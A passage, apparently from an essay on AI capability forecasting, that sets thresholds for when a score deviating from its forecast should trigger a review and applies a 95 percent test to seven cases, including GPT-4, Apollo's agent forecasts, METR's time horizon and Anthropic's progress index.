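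The deviation needed to trigger a review also depends on what the review involves. Rerunning a test and reading a sample of the transcripts takes a few days, so a deviation of 3 points is enough to justify it. With 20 tests, almost every model would have at least one score that far from its forecast, so the developer might as well make the check routine. Pausing training costs far more and needs a larger deviation, or a smaller one that remains after the rerun and transcript check.

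The same reasoning applies to Ho and colleagues' detector. If there is a 10 percent chance that the pace has doubled, and the detector always catches a doubling but raises a false alarm 38 percent of the time when there isn't one, fewer than one alarm in four is real. An alarm therefore justifies asking some questions, but not stopping a training run.

A more accurate forecast reduces both false alarms and missed jumps. With a threshold of 7.5 points, a forecast error with a standard deviation of 5.5 points gives 9 percent false alarms and 9 percent missed jumps. Halving the standard deviation reduces both to about 0.3 percent.

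### The seven cases

The table applies the 95 percent test to the seven cases, using published errors where they exist.

| Case | Baseline | Interval stated in advance | Result | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI's curves from small models | None | Loss on the curve | No |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Developer's forecast for each checkpoint | Required | No real run; 52 against 40 ± 5 in the invented example | Yes |
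| Public-model curves, 2024 | Other benchmark scores | 95% intervals on some curves | Scores inside them | No |
| Emergent abilities, 2022 | Random guessing | None | Scores far above guessing | Can't say |
| Apollo's agent forecasts, 2025 | Trend by release date | For dates, not scores | 76.8% against 54% on SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | Yes, narrowly |
| METR's time horizon, 2026 | Cotra's median of 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours (middle 60%) | About 40 hours | No |
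| Anthropic's index, 2026 | Company's earlier pace | None | 1.9 times that pace (1.5 to 2.8) | Yes |

McAleese's forecast of GPT-4 would not have led to a review either, because his miss of 7.0 points is less than one standard deviation for curves through public models. The test can't be applied to the emergent abilities because there is no forecast to compare them with.

With sampling noise added to the backtest error of Apollo's method, the SWE-bench Verified result is 2.3 standard deviations above the forecast. The team made four score forecasts, and the Bonferroni threshold for four is 2.5, so the result would not trigger a review after the correction. The 16-point miss on Cybench is almost as large in points, but Cybench has only 40 challenges, so sampling noise alone is about 7.5 points. That miss is an unremarkable 1.3 standard deviations.

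For Anthropic's index, a ratio of 1.9 would not trigger a rule that requires the pace to double, let alone one that requires a fivefold pace. But a surprise test is meant to detect any change in pace, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes a ratio of 1 (no change). Under the least favorable of METR's other assumptions, the ratio was 1.1, so a review should start by checking those assumptions.

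Cotra's forecast passes because her interval was wide. At the 95 percent level, only a horizon above about 75 hours, three times her median, would have triggered a review. A developer that changed its mind in March, as she did, could have registered a second forecast then and graded both in December.
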